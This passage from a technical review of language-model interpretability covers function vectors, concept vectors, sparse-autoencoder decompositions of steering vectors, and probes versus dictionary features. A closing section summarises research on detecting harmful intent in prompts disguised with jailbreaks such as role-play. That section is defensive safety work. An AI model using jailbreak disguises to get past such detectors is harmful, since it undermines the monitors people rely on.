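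Nadaf also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each task. After accounting for the task, this similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well the vectors transferred. Many pairs with a similarity above 0.80 transferred with less than 40% accuracy.

### Causing a task and encoding it

Write $v_{t,f}$ for the vector for task $t$ extracted from prompts in format $f$. A causal test adds $v_{t,f}$ to a prompt in some other format $g$ and checks whether the model performs $t$. An invariance test compares $v_{t,f}$ with $v_{t,g}$. A vector can pass the causal test and fail the invariance test, as a small example shows. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, all at right angles:

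$$\begin{aligned}
\text{antonym, open-ended}&=(3,0,1,0)\\
\text{antonym, multiple-choice}&=(0,3,1,0)\\
\text{plural, open-ended}&=(3,0,0,1)
\end{aligned}$$

The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of $1/10=0.1$, while the two open-ended vectors, which are for different tasks, have a similarity of $9/10=0.9$. If the model's later layers use only the last two entries to select the task, each vector will trigger the right task in either format. But anyone comparing the vectors by cosine similarity would conclude that they encode the format.

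Conversely, a vector might be identical in every format but have no effect because no later layer uses it.

### One concept in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ran both tests on the same four models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen 2.5. They chose seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The multiple-choice prompts listed four words marked (a) to (d), and the model had to answer with a letter.

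The researchers selected heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged over all three formats. They then computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the top few heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was the word itself, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the grouping.

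Next they looked for heads whose outputs did group by concept, using a method from neuroscience called *representational similarity analysis*. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal pattern, which has a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept and a 0 everywhere else. Here is a made-up case with four prompts and two heads.

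| Pair of prompts | Ideal | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

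Head A matches the ideal order exactly and scores 1. Head B groups prompts by format and scores −0.5. This calculation doesn't measure whether either head affects the model's answer.

Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a *concept vector*. Concept vectors and function vectors use mostly different heads, though in similar layers. In all four models, the top five heads of each kind had no overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four. Concept vectors grouped by concept across formats but kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 between those from the same type of question. Steering is a more independent test, because the grouping is partly a result of the researchers choosing heads for it.

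### Sweet, sucré or a bracket

In the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of English-to-French translation with examples of a second task, and the researchers tried to steer the model towards the second task. In one prompt, the second task was antonyms and the query was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

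| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore made the model apply the right relation, but in French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer.

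Across all the concepts, function vectors had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from the same format as the test prompt. They often lost this advantage when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. The effects of concept vectors depended less on the format. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of a French answer almost as much as those from French prompts did. These vectors seem to promote translation or foreign languages in general, rather than French specifically.

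In a further test, the antonym examples were in Spanish and the competing task was translation into English. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. This is good evidence that the vectors represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym", with the prompt supplying the language.

The researchers built the vectors from one to five heads and multiplied them by 10 or 15 before adding them. Todd and colleagues used 10 to 100 heads and added the sum without scaling it. Scaling the vectors up may exaggerate the format effects, because it amplifies the format part along with the task part.

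Concept vectors also have a serious weakness, because they did almost nothing on prompts with no examples. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already suggested, but could not introduce one.

Patching gave the same result. The researchers inserted heads' average outputs from one format into shuffled prompts in another, for all six ordered pairs of formats in Llama 3.1 70B. For every pair, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one from the function vector and none from the concept vector. The largest effect was 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English, but only 0.02 in the opposite direction. A head's output on multiple-choice prompts can therefore help restore the answer to an open-ended question, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly at right angles.

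Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They argue that cosine similarity would reveal a shared linear code for the concept. But the two antonym vectors in the four-number example have exactly the same task part and a similarity of only 0.1, so a low similarity does not rule out a shared code. A better check would compare differences between tasks within each format. In the example, antonym minus plural is $(0,0,1,-1)$ in both formats, because the format part cancels. The measured similarities show that function vectors contain a lot of information about format, but they leave open whether a smaller, format-free part is what triggers the task.

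### Instructions and examples

People usually tell a model what to do instead of showing it ten examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the extraction method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each of about 50 tasks.

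The researchers then needed a corrupted prompt. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of about the same length and probability that gave no information about the task. The replacement was a string of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They selected similar heads with all three kinds of text, so they averaged the results.

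In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Most of the attention heads identified using instructions differed from those identified using examples. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in the two Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the two Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the two mechanisms partly overlap.

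Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which might mean that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector.

Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors by selecting heads using instructions and averaging those heads' outputs on examples, then did the reverse. Both kinds of mixed vector performed worse than ordinary function vectors, but heads selected with instructions generally worked better on examples than heads selected with examples worked on instructions. Following an instruction seems to use heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples seem to contribute little to following instructions.

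Instruction vectors also worked much better in models that had been through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When the researchers added vectors from post-trained models to the original base models, three of the base models came close to the post-trained models' accuracy. Those base models could evidently already use the vectors but couldn't reliably produce them from an instruction.

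Different heads can still write similar vectors, so these results do not rule out a common code. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their methods did not find one.

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about models that take both text and pictures. In one task, the text examples pair foods with colours, such as "Persimmon" with "orange", and the query is a picture of a food. They took a task vector from the text examples, as Hendel and colleagues had, and inserted it into the picture prompt.

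In the Idefics2 model, this gave an average accuracy of 51% over six tasks, compared with 18% for putting the text examples in the prompt and 43% for putting picture examples there. Vectors from instructions worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two worked better still.

Luo and colleagues describe the task vector as invariant to whether the task comes as text, pictures or instructions. Most of their evidence comes from transfer, which tests the vector's causal effect. They also plotted the vectors in two dimensions, where vectors from text and picture examples grouped mainly by task. This grouping is relevant to invariance, and it differs from what Opiełka and colleagues found for multiple choice. One possible reason is that the text and picture examples had the same "Q:" and "A:" layout and called for the same kind of answer, so the model was answering under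 similar conditions. Those conditions differ more between an open-ended question and a list of lettered options.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the usual explanation of in-context learning was the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "Alice Smith" appears in a text and "Alice" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Smith". Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in the ablation study described earlier. To score heads for induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy.

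In 7 of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing a large set of induction heads therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top heads of one kind intact when they ablated the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

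Earlier researchers had credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, which compared how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text to show how much it benefits from context in general. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

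The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more capable function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall as their attention spreads over more uses. This wouldn't easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

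These ablations are strong evidence that function-vector heads cause in-context learning in larger models. But every prompt presented the task through ten examples, so we cannot tell from these results whether the same heads would matter, or produce the same outputs, if the task were given as an instruction.

### Relations in pictures

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* extends the extraction procedure to pictures. The model sees pictures of several objects and has to name the one that has a certain relation to another, such as the object above the cup. Four example pictures show which relation is meant. In the corrupted prompts, each example shows a different relation. The researchers chose a separate set of ten heads for each relation, whereas Todd and colleagues used the same set for every task.

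The procedure found a small group of influential heads in the middle layers of both models, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. But the extracted vectors were weak, giving Qwen3-VL an accuracy of 23.3% on artificial pictures with objects that had not appeared before, compared with 21.3% from examples in the prompt. Each picture contained five objects besides the one in the question, so guessing among those five would score 20%.

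The researchers then trained the vectors directly on 1,000 more pictures, without changing the model, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. This shows that a single added vector can make Qwen3-VL perform the task well, but it is not evidence that the model computes such a vector by itself. In OpenFlamingo, the same training raised accuracy only from 11% to 13.6%.

Two other results are more encouraging. The researchers combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations such as "above left", using a single example to set the weights. Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% this way, compared with 28.7% when given four examples in the prompt. In OpenFlamingo, vectors extracted from artificial pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs. This test changed the kind of picture but not the wording of the question.

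The similarities between these vectors are another reason not to judge them by cosine alone. In OpenFlamingo, the vectors for "above" and "below" had a similarity of 0.94, and every pair of relations scored at least 0.90. In Qwen3-VL, the similarity between "above" and "below" was 0.01. The high values in OpenFlamingo could mean that the model barely distinguishes the relations, which would fit its poor accuracy. The vectors could also share a large component common to every prompt of this kind and differ only in a small remainder that identifies the relation. Telling these explanations apart would require intervening on the remainder alone.

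## Can a function vector be written as a sum of sparse features?

A function vector makes a model perform a task, but it is a single list of thousands of numbers, and decoding it into tokens explains only part of its effect. Dictionary features usually come with descriptions. If the antonym vector were roughly the sum of ten described features, a researcher could read the list, find the ones that carry the task, and drop any that only reflect the layout of the prompts. Function vectors and dictionary features lie in the same space, so the sum is easy to write down:

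$$v\approx\sum_i c_i f_i.$$

The coefficients $c_i$ are hard to find. The obvious approach is to feed $v$ to the encoder of a pretrained autoencoder.

### Why the encoder misleads

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried to write a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to its behaviour, as a sum of sparse features. They took multiple-choice questions about such changes and recorded Gemma 2 2B's activation at the answer letter, once with the answer that accepts the change and once with the other answer. The average difference between the two activations is a *steering vector*. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model more willing to accept changes.

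They passed this vector through a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 features. The two most active were feature 4888, at 95.0, and feature 15603, at 36.3. When they passed in a vector of zeros, the same two features were again the most active, at 89.1 and 35.9. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, also had the same top two features. The encoder's output was therefore almost unrelated to the vectors' contents.

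The cause is the encoder's learned offsets. Activations at this layer share a component that is constant for all text and points strongly away from feature 4888. The autoencoder learned an offset of about +86 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component, but the encoder still adds the offset. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the offsets outweigh them. Making the vector longer reduces that imbalance but can't restore the missing component.

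The second problem is that a steering vector can work partly by *reducing* features, while the encoder allows only coefficients of zero or more. Take two features whose directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and suppose that

$$v=f_1-0.5f_2.$$

The readings are 1 and −0.5. Even with no offsets, a ReLU encoder keeps the first and sets the second to zero, so the reconstruction is just $f_1$. The squared length of $v$ is $1+0.25=1.25$, and the reconstruction loses 0.25 of that, or a fifth. It could lose much more than a fifth of the vector's effect on behaviour if the vector works mainly by suppressing $f_2$.

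This is common. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were more active with the unwanted answer than with the wanted one. For all seven behaviours, about half of the 100 features that differed most between the two answers were more active with the unwanted one.

A dropped negative component can also reappear as a positive component on another feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the prompts with the unwanted answer, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 14004, and the encoder marked it as active. The same thing happens in the example if we add a third direction $f_3$ at right angles to $f_1$, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to $f_2$. Its reading is $-0.5\times-0.82=0.41$, and the reconstruction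 becomes $f_1+0.41f_3$. This loses only about 7% of the squared length, compared with 20% before, but the explanation now includes a feature that had nothing to do with how $v$ was made.

A vector may not always have a single right description. Mayne and colleagues point out that when two features have nearly opposite directions, adding the same vector could lower the first feature in one activation and raise the second in a different one. The vector's meaning would then depend on the activation it was added to.

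Function vectors are sums of average head outputs, while these steering vectors are differences between activations. Both problems probably still apply to function vectors. The outputs of a few heads lack most of what the residual stream normally contains, including any constant component from other layers. Heads can also write the negative of a feature to remove it from the stream.

### Decomposing before subtracting

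For steering vectors, Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but each reconstruction introduces its own errors.

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, had already tried something similar on GPT-2 XL. Their steering vector was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They measured how often the steered model used wedding words and how much steering damaged its predictions on ordinary text. The difference between the SAE reconstructions of the two activations was worse than the original vector at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

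Conmy and Nanda built a vector from the ten most active features of the positive sentence. It worked much better when they also subtracted the top three or five features found only in the negative sentence. These features seemed to concern the word "constantly", and the researchers could not say why subtracting them helped. When they hand-picked the features that looked relevant to weddings, the resulting vector was much worse than the original.

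In their other, simpler example, a vector for anger did worse than a single dictionary feature that was active on "Anger". The vector was made by subtracting the activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger", and the feature accounted for only 16% of the total activity on the "Anger" token. However, the test counted angry words in the output, which favours a feature that promotes such words directly. An abstract operation such as "give the opposite" is a harder case because it is not tied to particular words.

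### Searching for a sparse sum

Another approach keeps the autoencoder's dictionary, discards its encoder, and searches for each vector's coefficients separately. In a note published alongside Conmy and Nanda's, Lewis Smith calls this *inference-time optimisation*. The simplest version, *matching pursuit*, picks the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. It never revises earlier coefficients, which causes errors when the directions overlap.

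*Gradient pursuit* adjusts all the chosen coefficients at every step. If $r=v-\sum_i c_if_i$ is the remainder, it adds the direction with the largest reading $f_i\cdot r$ to the chosen set. It then sets $g_i=f_i\cdot r$ for the chosen features and $g_i=0$ for the rest, and updates

$$c\leftarrow\max(0,\;c+\eta g),\qquad \eta=\frac{u\cdot r}{u\cdot u},\qquad u=\sum_i g_if_i.$$

The step size $\eta$ is the one that most reduces the squared error. The method needs only matrix multiplications, so it runs fast on the chips used for language models.

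Without an encoder, there are no offsets, so a vector of zeros gets coefficients of zero. But the $\max(0,\cdot)$ in Smith's version still rules out negative coefficients. On $v=f_1-0.5f_2$, the first step chooses $f_1$ and leaves $-0.5f_2$. The readings are now 0, −0.5 and 0.41, so the second step chooses the irrelevant $f_3$, as the encoder did. A search that allowed negative coefficients would choose $f_2$ and recover $v$ exactly.

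Smith also compared the search with the encoder on ordinary activations for one example feature. The two methods gave similar coefficients when the feature was strongly active, but barely correlated ones when it was weakly active. The weak features listed in a decomposition may therefore depend as much on the algorithm as on the vector.

### Features that carry out a task

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied both approaches to task vectors. They made these vectors by averaging activations at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", and worked mostly with Gemma 1 2B, on 23 tasks. The encoder returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had noticeably less effect than the original vector. Inference-time optimisation also failed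 to preserve the effect using only a few features.

Both methods try to match the vector's numbers, and a vector can contain a lot that has no bearing on the task. The researchers therefore optimised for the task itself. Their method, *task vector cleaning*, starts from the encoder's coefficients $\theta$, adds the resulting sum of features to prompts with no examples, and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

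$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the negative log probability of the right answers, and the second is the L1 penalty. In Gemma 1 2B, this method removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect. It removed 50 to 80% across a range of dictionaries and models, including Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.

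A sparse sum that works better than the original vector is a success, but it may not show what the original vector contained, because cleaning searches for any sparse sum that makes the model do the task. Showing that the original vector contained the features found by cleaning requires separate evidence.

In ordinary text, many of the surviving features were active just before a task was completed, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call them *task-execution features*. The antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word appears. A feature for translation into English is active on the opening bracket in "joie de vivre (joy of life". In the arrow prompts, 90% of these features' activity was on the arrows. The antonym feature responds to the same relation in two quite different layouts, which hints that it depends less on format than a whole function vector does. The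 study did not test multiple-choice questions, where function vectors changed most.

Adding a single execution feature usually improved the model's predictions on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation was an exception, because tasks that translated from English shared a generic feature for translating into a foreign language and needed another feature to specify which language. This fits Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors from Spanish prompts also promoted French answers.

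The researchers then looked for the features that matter when the model works from real examples, with no added vector. They adapted the circuit method of Marks and colleagues and found the execution features again, along with a second group, the *task-detection features*. About 97% of the detection features' activity falls on the outputs of the examples. For instance, a detection feature for antonyms is active on "cold", which completes the pair "hot → cold". With the attention patterns held fixed, ablating the detection features reduced the activity of the matching execution features on most tasks. The effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into the "-ing" form.

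This is better evidence than cleaning alone because it shows the features are active in a normal run. It also partly explains where the task signal comes from, which a function vector does not. When the researchers ablated the most important features for one task until the circuit's faithfulness score fell to 0.3, this mostly harmed that task and closely related ones.

A few features can stand in for a task vector, but the model's own computation of the task involves many more, and the account of it is far from complete. Degrading a task took several hundred ablations. Circuits of 500 components, counting a feature separately for each type of token, reached an average faithfulness of only 0.6. The circuit search covered only layers 10 to 17 of one 18-layer model, Gemma 1 2B, although execution features also appeared in the other models.

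### Removing what doesn't belong

Decomposing a vector into dictionary features can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the vector. Vectors computed from contrasting sets of texts pick up accidental differences between the sets along with the intended concept. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses an autoencoder to separate the concept from this noise, and reports higher steering success rates than with the unfiltered vectors. This supports using dictionary features as a filter more strongly than it supports using them as an explanation, because discarding noise can help even if the remaining features have misleading descriptions.

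Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch between activations and steering vectors by training a new autoencoder on differences between activations. They take each token's activation in one set of texts, find the most similar activation in the other set, and subtract. The autoencoder has only 16 features, about four of which are active at a time. Its coefficients still can't be negative, but that matters less because the dictionary can learn $-f_2$ as a separate direction.

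One experiment contrasted medical questions and answers with general ones, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The usual averaged vector pushed replies towards a mixture of medical themes. The learned directions pushed them towards narrower themes, such as cell signalling, clinical treatment, or references to research studies. To measure this, the researchers had a language model name the main concept that steering had introduced into each of 128 replies, then computed how similar the names were. At the middle layer of Llama, the average similarity was 0.18 for the averaged vector and 0.46 for the learned directions. The learned directions had the higher average in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer.

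Part of this gain arises because language models had first removed directions that were irrelevant, unclear or redundant. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences, those improved too, though the autoencoder's directions still did better in most settings. Singular value decomposition, a standard method with no sparsity, found some of the same medical themes but also directions about climate change and environmental damage.

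Another experiment contrasted unsafe with safe replies. The averaged "unsafe" vector contained a component for declining requests, which opposed the rest of the vector. Removing that component changed the model's behaviour, mainly at the earlier of the two layers tested. A single vector can therefore combine parts with opposing effects, which its overall effect wouldn't reveal. A drawback of this approach is that each dictionary is specific to one pair of datasets, so its features have to be interpreted from scratch for each new pair.

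### Countries and capitals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) group features directly instead of decomposing a task vector. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples, and took the five most active features for each token at every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, and discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining groups often corresponded to a concept, such as China, or to a relation, such as "capital of", which is the part a function vector is meant to carry.

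The researchers tested the groups on a differently worded question about China's capital, with no examples. When they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model's answer became "Abuja". Replacing the capital group with the language group gave "Chinese", and making both changes gave "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the expected answer.

| Task | Concept changed (%) | Relation changed (%) | Both changed (%) |
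|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translating a word | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Transforming a verb | 48 | 23 | 19 |

For countries, this is strong evidence that the model can combine an operation and its object from separate sets of features. TheVERY result also extends somewhat beyond the prompts that the groups came from, because the test questions had a different format. Using only the most influential feature from each group lowered the three success rates for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%, so these single features produced most of the effect.

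The features' descriptions were less reliable than their effects. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming. A function vector rewritten as a list of such features would be only as readable as those descriptions. Deng and colleagues also had to choose and combine groups by hand, using different rules for different tasks, and the study covered only ten countries, eleven words and eight verbs.

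The results for verbs are the most relevant to function vectors. Switching to a new relation worked 81% of the time for "first letter" but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. The researchers argue that groups for currencies or German words work by promoting a particular class of tokens, and the opposites of words don't form a class. They suggest that attention heads carry these relations instead, as Todd and colleagues' results would imply.

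Yet Kharlapenko and colleagues did find dictionary features for antonyms in an earlier Gemma model. They measured any improvement in the probability of the right answer, while Deng and colleagues required the steered model to produce it. Deng and colleagues also kept only the five most active features per token, which could easily miss the relevant ones, since important features are not always among the most active. The failure on antonyms is therefore evidence that coactivation is a poor way to find such tasks, not that the dictionary lacks features for them.

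## Do sparse features beat simpler tools?

Researchers can find an antonym direction without a sparse autoencoder by averaging a model's activations over prompts that demonstrate antonyms. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more compute, which raises two questions about what it adds. The first is whether its features detect concepts and steer models better than simpler tools do. The second is whether the directions in its learned dictionary are the units in which the model computes. The answers could differ. A useful dictionary might divide activations in ways that the model does not, and a classifier trained on the exact concept someone wants to detect might outperform even a perfect list of the model's own features.

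### Probes and averages

The main competitor is the *linear probe*. It needs example texts, each labelled as containing the concept or not, and it turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The *difference of means* is even simpler. Its direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

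The difference of means and the best probe can point in different directions. Suppose a concept shifts activations by $(1,1)$, and everything else in the text causes variation that is three times as wide along the second entry as along the first. The difference of means is $(1,1)$, but the best probe points along $(1,\tfrac19)$ because the second entry varies more for reasons unrelated to the concept. The probe is therefore better at detecting the concept, but adding its direction to an activation reproduces only part of the shift that the concept normally causes.

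Someone using an autoencoder has to choose which of its thousands of features represents the concept, and much of the disagreement about its usefulness comes from that choice.

### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools on 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a matching dictionary feature. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary replies. The evaluation texts also included harder cases that used a related word in a different sense. The tests covered two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models.

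AUROC measures detection performance. It is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, and guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table gives averages over the four layers.

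| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

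ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both tasks from the labelled texts.

The low detection score for sparse features reflects their descriptions more than the features themselves. Using the labelled texts to choose a feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions are partly responsible for the low score. But 0.917 is barely higher than the score of a classifier that only counts words. That classifier's high score suggests that most of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone, so the benchmark is not a demanding test of meaning.

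Prompting was easily the best way to steer, as one might expect with models trained to follow instructions. Among the methods that add a vector, sparse features were not far behind the difference of means, which did better on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than sparse features. Choosing sparse features by how well they detect concepts didn't improve steering either.

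### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features for AxBench's steering result. Their method selects features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. They decode the feature into the 20 tokens that it promotes most. Then they amplify it while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the feature's *output score* is

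$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

minus the same quantity without amplification. This takes a single run and no labelled texts.

One feature in layer 8 is strongly active on the word "primary", but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it heavily made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if it were continuing a text that contained "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Features with a high output score were mostly in later layers, as Liu and Deng's results would suggest.

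Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
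| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtered features scored about three times as high as Wu and colleagues had reported, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, most of the gain appeared before any filtering, so it must come from other differences in how the two teams steered. The filter also seems to make the test easier. Each concept in AxBench comes from one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods were tested on all 500 concepts. Among features drawn at random from every layer, even a threshold ten times as lenient removed about 60%.

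Sparse features can therefore steer much better than AxBench suggested, but only if the dictionary has a suitable feature for the user's concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds support from several other tasks and steering methods. It found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for producing it. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe steered about equally well, which suggests using several of them together.

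### Harmful requests in new disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, a task closer to safety work. They expected sparse features to have an advantage when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. A probe on the whole activation can fit any accidental pattern that separates harmful from harmless training prompts, while a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have fewer such patterns to fit.

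The training data mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. Some of the harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get a model to comply, such as a role-play scenario. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The shifted test set came from different prompt collections and included jailbreaks that were absent from training and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A good detector therefore had to classify prompts by what the user wanted, regardless of any jailbreak or harmful text they contained.

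A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single sparse feature could fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

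The autoencoder's dictionary missed some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.002 on the familiar test set and by 0.048 on the shifted one.

It is unclear why the features did so badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be one, but the autoencoder learned those concepts poorly. Smith and colleagues guess that there are several causes. They also came to doubt that even an ideal dictionary would necessarily beat a linear probe on this task.

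The dictionary did help clean the training data. One of the best features for separating the original training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers, so the sparse features contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed them.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

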